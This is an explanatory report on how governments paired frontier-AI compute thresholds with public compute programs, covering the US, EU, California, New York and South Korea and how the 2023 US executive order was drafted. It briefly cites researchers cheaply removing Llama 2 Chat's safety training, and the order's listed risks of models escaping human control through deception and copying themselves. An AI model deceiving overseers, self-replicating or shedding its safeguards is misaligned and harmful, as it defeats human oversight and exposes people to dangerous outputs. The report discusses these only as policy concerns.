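# How governments have paired compute thresholds for frontier AI with public compute programs

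## What compute thresholds and public compute programs are

A compute threshold is a set amount of computing power ("compute") above which developers who train an AI model take on legal duties. In a public compute program, a government pays for compute for researchers, small firms and public bodies that cannot afford enough of their own. Several governments have adopted these policies since 2023. In this report, a "package" means that one government has adopted both in the same period, whether or not in one law.

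### Training compute and how to count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. A language model trains on trillions of words and word fragments, called tokens. This work is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

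Training compute is the total number of operations performed, which is different from the number a machine can perform per second, although the abbreviations look alike. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros). A thousand such chips running for a week would use the same training compute as one chip running for a thousand weeks.

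The first US rules used both measures. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and separately required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual rate for language models at 20% to 60% of the theoretical maximum. At those rates, the run would take roughly three to eight weeks.

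A developer can count training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other method needs only the design of the model and the amount of text. For a standard language model the estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, applies the formula to a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about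 130 times as much training compute.

The formula omits some of the arithmetic, especially the part that grows with the length of each text, but the error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

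Deciding which compute to count toward a threshold is harder than calculating the total. Developers first train a model on a broad mass of text (pre-training) and then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the most common refinement, usually added only about 1% more compute. That reason has weakened. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The AI Act and California's law both count the later training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must also count the compute used to produce any privately generated training text, including text it discarded. It may leave out failed experiments, safety testing and, more importantly, the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to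 imitate. A capable model's official total can therefore understate the compute used to develop it.

### Why regulators use it

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that they can be applied before there is a model to test. A company about to spend millions on a training run knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts. A regulator notified at this stage learns which developer to watch, though they add that it learns little about risk, since there is still no model to examine.

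Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that predict text better tend to have broader abilities. The relation is weaker for any single skill. It is weaker still for recent models that do much of their reasoning while answering a question, because that computation happens after training and isn't counted. Better algorithms weaken it further, as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds in general "often imperfect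 but necessary tools".

Training compute is also roughly proportional to the cost of chips and electricity, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups and applies to the few companies that can pay for the largest runs. The number of companies covered depends on the date, because training compute keeps growing. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year, a rate at which the largest runs would cover the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds in about twenty months. The training compute for Llama 3.1 405B was already almost four times the EU threshold, but less than half the American one.

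A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. One company may train many of these models, so the number of firms with duties should be a good deal smaller. Even so, Erben and colleagues thought 10^25 too low for a regulator who wants to examine only the ten or twenty most advanced models, and recommended 10^26.

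### What happens above a threshold

A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold has three broad kinds of duties: telling the government or the public about the model, assessing the serious harms it might cause, and protecting it against theft.

The American order mostly required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The AI Act requires more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, test the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on. The threshold creates a presumption, which the developer may contest by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the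 threshold.

California relies more on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same compute threshold, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

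Some of these texts also set a second, lower threshold. The American order set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. In the EU, 10^23 FLOP is one sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. Unless a lower number is given, "the threshold" means 10^26 in the United States and 10^25 in the EU.

None of these measures bans large training runs or requires a developer to get a license before starting one, so "restriction" is a loose term for them. A company that does the required testing, reporting and security work may train as large a model as it can afford, although the EU's duty to reduce risks could affect whether or how it releases the model.

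Governments can also use triggers other than compute. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term, and in June 2026 he signed another that has no compute threshold. It instead directs three agencies to set a threshold using classified tests of a model's hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. That framework is voluntary, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

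### What a public compute program provides

A public compute program gives people time on computers they could not otherwise use, free or at a subsidized price. Applicants, typically university researchers or small companies, propose a project and, if successful, receive an allocation, usually a number of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. Many programs also provide datasets, ready-made models, or staff who help newcomers run their code.

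These programs are meant to relieve a shortage of computing power. One of the small models in the European Commission's guidelines, with a billion parameters, took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips. A university group with eight H100s would need more than five years to train it, while a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 H100s, could supply the same number of GPU-hours in less than a day. An academic who wants to check a company's claims about a large model, or try a different way of building one, can be unable to afford the necessary compute.

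Governments also worry about competition. The 2023 order listed computing power among the "key assets" that dominant firms might use to disadvantage smaller rivals. Cheap public compute gives a start-up an alternative to relying on those firms, but only if the allocation is big enough for its work.

The programs differ greatly in size and purpose. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation leads, gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and models. The EU's AI factories are centers built around public supercomputers with up to about 25,000 AI chips, and serve companies as well as scientists. The EU also plans "gigafactories", funded mostly with private money, that would have about 100,000 chips each and could train the largest models.

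A public compute program may also exist on paper without having a working computer. The California act creates a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, but this part of the act takes effect only if the state provides the money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the act as establishing the cluster itself.

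### The packages, and two questions about them

| Government | Compute threshold | Threshold dates | Public compute program | Program dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110) | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 | NAIRR pilot | Began January 2024 |
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP (AI Act) | Duties from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | AI factories | Legal basis July 2024; first sites chosen December 2024 |
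| California | 10^26 operations (SB 53) | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | CalCompute (design stage) | Plan due January 2027, if funded |
| New York | 10^26 operations (RAISE Act) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force January 2027 | Empire AI, a shared computing center for universities | State funding from 2024 |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP (decree under the AI Basic Act) | In force January 2026 | State-purchased GPUs for researchers and firms | Funded 2025 |

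The pairing shown in the table may have been a conditional bargain, in which one side accepted the duties in return for the compute, or the reverse. Governments may also have adopted the two policies together because AI was on everyone's agenda and officials acted on all their ideas about it at once. Theoretical arguments for pairing can explain why someone would want such a bargain, but they cannot establish that anyone made one. Better evidence comes from the legal texts, the record of how officials and legislators wrote them, and comparison with governments that adopted only one of the policies or later dropped one.

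The other question is how the thresholds and the programs have fared up to December 2026. The evidence on thresholds is what regulators have enforced and how many models have exceeded them, and the evidence on programs is who received compute, how much they got, and what outside reviewers found. A calculation then shows whether anyone could train a model above a threshold with the compute that a public program provides.

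## The arguments for and against pairing the two

A government can adopt a compute threshold or a public compute program without the other. Supporters of pairing them argue that large and small projects need different treatment, and that people accept limits more readily when they get something in return. Some critics fear that public compute spreads the abilities regulators want to watch, while others think there is too little of it to matter.

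### Duties for the largest runs, support for the rest

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the early case for using compute as a policy tool. They argue that governments struggle to control data, algorithms and finished models because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. AI chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. A large cluster draws too much power to hide easily, its owner can turn users away, and an inspector can count the chips.

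"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that compute gives governments three capacities. A reporting threshold provides "visibility", because officials learn who is training the largest models. Steering compute toward preferred users, which the paper calls "allocation", gives officials some influence over who builds what. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is one of its examples. "Enforcement" means stopping runs that break the rules, for instance with chips that will not start a very large job until several parties approve it. The paper calls that idea speculative, and none of the enacted thresholds relies on it.

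The division by size comes from their advice on limiting the harm such powers could do. They would leave out small-scale compute altogether, because monitoring everyone's computing would be a huge intrusion. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. In early 2024 they estimated that renting enough cloud compute for a 10^26-operation training run would cost at least $100 million, though the chip speeds and hourly prices they list imply about $520 million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the few companies able to pay would train such a model only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of the cost of the run.

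There are separate reasons to fund research below the threshold. Academic compute has grown far more slowly than industry's, and Sastry and colleagues think this helps explain why many computer science professors have moved to companies. That leaves fewer professors to train students or check companies' claims about their models. Markets also tend to underfund work whose benefits its producers cannot sell, such as AI safety research, and when chips are scarce, rich firms outbid the nonprofits that might do this work.

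Both reasons are sound within their limits, but neither depends on the other. A government that accepted both would adopt both policies, and if it later repealed one, the case for the other would be just as strong. The argument from size therefore fits a package adopted without bargaining.

The amount of compute used is also an unreliable guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance at that task with fewer than 10^23 operations of training. Sastry and colleagues also cite researchers who spent $200 and used a single GPU to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which then answered most harmful requests. A modest public allocation would easily cover work on that scale. They therefore want some oversight of subsidized compute as well, noting that in other sciences poorly supervised grants have paid for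 unjustifiably risky research. If governments took that advice, projects in the lower tier would face somewhat more oversight than the simple version of the design suggests.

### Access in return for restraint

The other argument for pairing is an analogy to nuclear diplomacy. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In exchange, they kept access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognized nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament. One agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities.

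*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a similar exchange for AI. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips away from states that refuse to join. O'Keefe explicitly presents benefit-sharing as compensation to states for the costs of regulating AI and controlling exports. It could include cheap access to finished models, computing capacity to run them, help building local expertise, or cash.

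Belfield proposes a stricter condition on access to chips. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and check whether each country's rules met them. Members of a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified. A country that fell out of compliance would lose its supply until it complied again. Belfield thinks the threat would work quickly because chips become outdated too fast for a country to rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, starting with a registry of chips and random audits, and withholding chips from uncertified countries only as the last step.

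Belfield suggests a domestic version, in which a government could let companies accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if they submit to oversight. This is the closest idea in this literature to a conditional package within one country, but it offers companies permission to buy chips on the market rather than access to public compute.

Both writers see weaknesses in the nuclear analogy. Enriched uranium has few uses, while AI chips have many harmless ones, so restricting chips does more collateral damage. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept shared compute or model files and keep them after leaving the agreement, which is harder to do with a promise of future deliveries. Some countries in the Global South also feel that the IAEA's programs delivered less than promised, which makes the nuclear precedent for sharing benefits less encouraging.

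Belfield concedes that a chips treaty would, like the NPT, divide the world into countries allowed a technology and countries denied it, and that it would encourage smuggling and might antagonize China. Belfield answers that American export controls already have these drawbacks, and that a treaty would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access. This is persuasive only if the controls are permanent. In 2025 a US rule sorted every country into one of three groups for access to chips, with close allies at the top and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia at the bottom (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The top and bottom groups were based on alliances and embargoes, not on how a country regulated its own AI developers. The Trump administration dropped the rule the month it was due to take effect.

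The treaty analogy has a bigger problem when applied to a package inside one country. Under the NPT, the state that accepts inspections also gets the reactor technology. In the American package, large AI companies accepted the reporting duties and university researchers got the compute. The researchers gave up nothing, since they were nowhere near the threshold, and the companies didn't need a free allocation. Such a package would be an exchange only if someone agreed to the duties because of the benefits. A legislator might vote for duties to get money for a local university. A European start-up might accept the AI Act more willingly if it expected to train a large model on a public supercomputer. Both are plausible, but they are claims about particular people and need evidence.

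### Capability moves below the line

Critics of pairing start from the way better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed for a given level of ability. If the requirement starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

compute needed = C / r^t.

Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, exactly the EU threshold, and the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year. After two years, a developer could match the original with 10^25 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a ninth of the threshold, too little to trigger the rules that covered the original.

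A threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability is near the low end of current estimates. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses about that figure, from a 2024 study of language models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three further estimates, all between roughly three and four. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the requirement falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, though the research group stresses how uncertain this is. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which puts the annual factor for recent models at 16 to 60.

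The estimates vary so widely partly because there is little data. The usual method is to pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fit a line to those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) accepts a line based on as few as three models. MIRI gets its figure of 60 by averaging many such lines, using weights the writer chose by judgment. Basing a law on the figure of 60 would be unwise, but a regulator who assumes 3 may be too lax.

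| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match a 10^25 FLOP model after one year | After two years | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, from the frontier, which gets more expensive as companies spend more to stay ahead. A threshold still covers the right companies if the concern is whatever the most advanced models can do. But if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, a model with that ability is just as dangerous when it costs a ninth as much to train.

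These two purposes call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it must fall as dangerous models take less compute to train. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. A threshold that tracked a fixed ability would drop to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period, 144 times lower, if the compute needed to reach that ability fell threefold a year.

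Proposals for updating the threshold tend to leave this choice open. Sastry and colleagues want a review at least once a year. Bommasani and colleagues would let regulators replace the measure as well as the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) do make the choice in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and they would convene an expert panel and adjust the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already change the EU threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

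If the threshold fell over time, after a few years it would cover models that universities train, and the researchers whom public compute is supposed to help would have to meet requirements designed for the largest companies. Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or lets developers train one model across many small clusters. Public programs may fund some of this research, which a government could not sensibly do while forbidding it.

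That conflict is real under a ban on large training runs, which is what Barnett has in mind. It is much weaker under the thresholds governments have enacted, which require testing and disclosure but leave everyone free to do research.

Another reply is that better algorithms mostly benefit developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale. Developers who kept scaling up at the frontier improved their efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who stayed small gained much less, closer to the ordinary improvement in hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a review that found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If these findings are right, a university with a small compute allocation is unlikely to discover the next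 large efficiency gain and will benefit less than frontier developers from earlier ones.

This reply weakens the charge that public compute erodes the threshold, but the threshold still erodes. A company can discover a technique on a huge cluster and then use it in a run just below 10^25. A small developer can also train on a larger model's outputs without counting that model's training toward the EU threshold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that restricting compute might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments. The enacted thresholds do not restrict compute, however, so this effect would do little to slow the erosion.

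Sastry and colleagues argue for public compute on the grounds that some dangerous abilities will eventually run on hardware too cheap and common to regulate. Before that happens, they say, society should use its largest machines to build defenses, for example in cybersecurity and against engineered diseases. This argument supports programs that select projects for their defensive value much more strongly than programs that give computing time to any good research proposal.

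### Too little compute, or money for the wrong firms

Other critics agree that researchers need compute but doubt that public programs provide enough. At the prices that Sastry and colleagues listed in early 2024, a single run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $52 million, excluding failed attempts and staff. The compute used in the largest runs is growing fourfold a year, so a program would have to quadruple its compute annually to remain the same fraction of the frontier. Belfield, writing in 2024, thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and concluded that no academic group or start-up could raise that much.

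The other half of the complaint is about where the money goes. A government can give researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud companies, or it can build a public machine. Credits are quicker, as Sastry and colleagues point out, because the companies already have the data centers and the expertise. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and credits can strengthen them further. Credits also make a country with no large cloud company of its own more dependent on foreign ones. A public machine avoids the cloud companies, though the government still has to buy its chips from the same few makers.

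Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists prefer subsidies in cash to subsidies in kind, such as compute. A laboratory could use cash to hire an engineer if it lacked one, and a large compute allocation is of little use to a group without the skills to run it. The case for compute is that companies sometimes buy so much chip capacity in advance that a researcher with a grant still cannot get any, a problem that reserved time on public machines solves.

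Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines who makes the rules. It builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities of fishers, farmers and herders had often managed shared resources for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the arrangements that lasted, most users could help change the rules, and monitors answered to the users. Garrido-Merchán counts the NAIRR and the EU's EuroHPC program as pooled resources of this general kind. The paper lists four threats to such arrangements: scarce compute, users who take without contributing, the conflict between scale and sustainability, and "openwashing", in which a company calls a system open while keeping control of what matters.

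The classification seems generous. A researcher who applies to a funding agency for computing time, under rules the agency wrote, is more like a grant-holder than a member of a fishing village. Ostrom's conditions are still useful for asking who sets a program's allocation rules and whether its users have any say in changing them.

Whether a program is too small depends on its purpose. If a government wants universities to train rivals to the best commercial models, almost any public budget will look inadequate. Teaching students, testing a company's claims or studying how a smaller model works takes far less. Public machines have also supported more ambitious projects. The BigScience collaboration, which Garrido-Merchán cites, used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce openly licensed large language models. Program records can show what people did with their allocations and whom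 the programs turned away, which is better evidence of whether a program is large enough than the ratio of a public budget to a private one.

The complaint about money is also relevant to whether anyone struck a bargain. Most large AI developers either belong to a big cloud company or have a partnership with one, according to Sastry and colleagues. If a public program buys its compute from those cloud companies, some of the regulated firms, or their close partners, also receive public money. They would then be the recipient missing from the treaty analogy. Such a deal would be strange, because companies would be accepting regulation in return for fairly minor contracts, and the claim that one was made would need direct evidence.

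### How to recognize a bargain

Theory alone cannot show that governments traded compute for restraint. The same documents could have come from officials who made that trade, officials who divided the field by size, or officials who acted on two separate lists of advice. None of the three papers can have prompted the American order of October 2023, because Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024, O'Keefe in July and Belfield in September, although the ideas may have circulated earlier. The papers are not independent, since O'Keefe and Belfield both co-wrote the February one. Theory also leaves open how large an allocation a program gives, and how many developers a threshold reaches, in practice.

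A conditional bargain should leave traces, and there are four tests for them:

1. One half is legally conditional on the other.
2. Identifiable parties each gave something up and got something for it.
3. People involved described the exchange at the time.
4. The halves stand or fall together.

The first test is the easiest to apply because it only requires reading the law. Belfield's proposed treaty would pass, because a country that lost its certification would lose its chips. A domestic law would pass if, for example, a company could use a public supercomputer only after meeting the duties for large models, or if those duties lapsed when the legislature stopped funding the computer. Putting a compute threshold and a public compute program in the same document is not enough, since executive orders and long bills routinely combine measures that have little to do with each other.

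Failing that test does not rule out a bargain, because politicians often make deals that never appear in the text. A legislator may drop an objection to one bill in return for support on another. Identifying such a deal requires both the second and third tests. The second requires naming a company, ministry or group of legislators that would have opposed one half and changed its position after getting the other. Showing that different people gained and lost is not enough, because that is true of nearly every policy. For the third, the best evidence is a negotiating record, letter or speech from the period in which someone links the two halves as an exchange. A speech that praises "safety and innovation" in the same sentence shows only that the speaker wanted both. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because people tend to remember their decisions as more strategic than they were.

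The fourth test needs the most care. A threshold and a compute program can disappear together because a new government opposes its predecessor's policies, and a program can outlive a threshold because it has its own budget and supporters. Stronger evidence of a deal would be that, when one half fails, the people who accepted the other half in exchange demand to be released from it. If a threshold disappears and nobody on either side of the supposed exchange tries to renegotiate, there was probably no deal.

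## The 2023 US executive order and how it was made

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4, on safety and security, contained the compute threshold, and section 5, on innovation and competition, contained the instruction to start the NAIRR pilot. The order also dealt with visas, patents, housing discrimination and veterans' health care. If the threshold and the pilot were a trade, there should be some evidence of it in the order's wording, in the history of the two proposals, or in what the people involved said.

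### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The White House defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still counted if it had safeguards against these uses.

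The order also set interim thresholds for Commerce to use until it defined permanent conditions, which it never finished doing. The thresholds were 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both included integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid them by switching types of arithmetic.

A company above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack. It had to report who owned and held the model's parameters, or weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests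 they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require them to run such tests in the meantime.

The duty to report computing clusters applied more widely, to companies, individuals and organizations of any kind. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a qualifying cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The connection speed matters because chips training one model must constantly exchange results. Reaching the computing threshold would take about 320,000 A100 chips running at peak speed.

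The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. Because the law was already in force, Biden did not need a new vote in Congress.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules would rest on a different law, which covers national emergencies. Until Commerce chose another test, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size limit.

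### The instruction on research compute

Section 5.2 required the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot of the NAIRR within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. The pilot was to pool computing power, data, models and training materials for researchers, and the NSF had to look for them in private companies as well as federal agencies. Within 45 days, agencies selected by the director had to list what they could contribute, along with the benefits and risks of including it.

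The instruction set no budget, minimum amount of compute or rule for choosing among applicants. It required the NSF to follow the recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force, so the drafters were adopting an existing plan.

| | Reporting duty (section 4.2) | NAIRR pilot (section 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSF |
| People affected | Developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters | Researchers |
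| Effect on them | They send information to the government | They gain access to compute, data, models and training |
| Law invoked | Defense Production Act | None named |
| Stated purpose | Safe and reliable AI, including for national defense | Partnerships for innovation, commercialization and reducing risk |
| Deadline | 90 days | 90 days |

### How far the text connects them

Neither provision mentions the other. Their shared 90-day deadline is weak evidence that they were linked, because the order set the same deadline for speeding up visa appointments and setting up a health task force.

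Their purposes overlap a little. The introduction to the NAIRR instruction lists "risk-mitigation methods" and trustworthy AI among its aims, so a researcher could reasonably have asked for pilot compute to study safety. The order also had the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, work with the NSF director on testing environments for AI. These links suggest that the drafters expected academic research to help make AI safer, but they do not make a researcher's access depend on a company's reports or a company's duties depend on the pilot.

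The order did not limit the size of pilot users' training runs or exempt them from reporting. A university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it, as a company would, but no university was close to that size. The day after the signing, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said she knew of no university with more than 1,000 GPUs, according to Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023). A thousand A100s have about one 320th of the speed at which a cluster had to be reported, and would need about ten years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

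Elsewhere in the order, the drafters did attach a condition to a public benefit. Section 4.4 called for a screening system to catch dangerous sequences in orders placed with companies that make DNA and similar molecules. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make it "a requirement of funding" that grant recipients buy only from suppliers who follow the system. The White House did not attach a similar condition to compute, though it could have, for example, required companies that supplied the NAIRR, or researchers who used it, to follow NIST's testing guidance.

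### The campaign for a research resource

The NAIRR began as an idea for helping universities, well before the order and before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of an annual defense bill. The act directed the NSF to set up a task force on whether such a resource was feasible, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The task force published its final report in January 2023.

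Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) was the most visible academic advocate. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King et al., 2021) offered a blueprint for a "National Research Cloud". Li, who co-directed the institute and helped lead the campaign, also sat on the federal task force that wrote the recommendations the order later adopted.

Li took the case to Biden at a meeting in San Francisco on June 20, 2023. According to ITPro Today, she asked for a national store of computing power and data as part of what she called a "moonshot investment". Ten days later, Stanford HAI (2023) published an account of the meeting by Li and Rob Reich, a colleague at the institute. They argued that industry had left universities and government in supporting roles. By their count, industry had produced 32 significant AI breakthroughs in the previous year, universities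 three and government none. They complained that Britain's proposed public research cloud was five times the size of the American one.

Li and Reich wrote that "careful regulation is crucial" but warned that stifling innovation could let another country take the lead. They did not offer to support regulation in return for compute, and their case for the NAIRR did not depend on anyone proposing a threshold.

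Separately, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, which would have permanently established the research resource, the NAIRR. Representative Anna Eshoo, a co-sponsor, spoke at Stanford the day after Biden signed the order. John Etchemendy, Li's co-director, told the same audience that the pilot was a step toward passing the bill. Li described colleagues who had to delete video from a hospital research project because they had nowhere to store it. She was still campaigning for the bill in March 2024, when she attended Biden's State of the Union address as Eshoo's guest. For its academic supporters, the order was a partial success in a campaign that had started years earlier.

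### The proposals behind the threshold

The threshold came from a different group, who worked on national security and the risks of advanced AI. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI, had argued in a 2020 article that computing power mattered more than data in competition between countries. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, he recalled that a small group of White House staff shared this view in 2021. They spent that year and the next preparing limits on exports of AI chips to China. By the time the administration turned to domestic rules, some of its staff already saw compute as a way for government to influence AI.

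The order's 10^26 figure was in print by July 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues suggested treating any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. They acknowledged that such a rule would cover some harmless models, and that someone could take an openly released model from below the threshold and train it past it. They also suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as algorithms improved, but the order left updates to the Secretary of Commerce.

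That same month, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test new models before release and protect their weights. The order's reporting duty covered much of the same activity, so these companies had accepted part of its substance three months before the order made any promises to researchers.

The closest match is Jeff Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before the signing. Alstott worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and had previously worked on technology policy at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also recommended reporting of large clusters,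 identity checks on customers running very large computations, and screening of DNA orders. All of these subjects reappeared in section 4. He did not mention public compute for researchers in the testimony.

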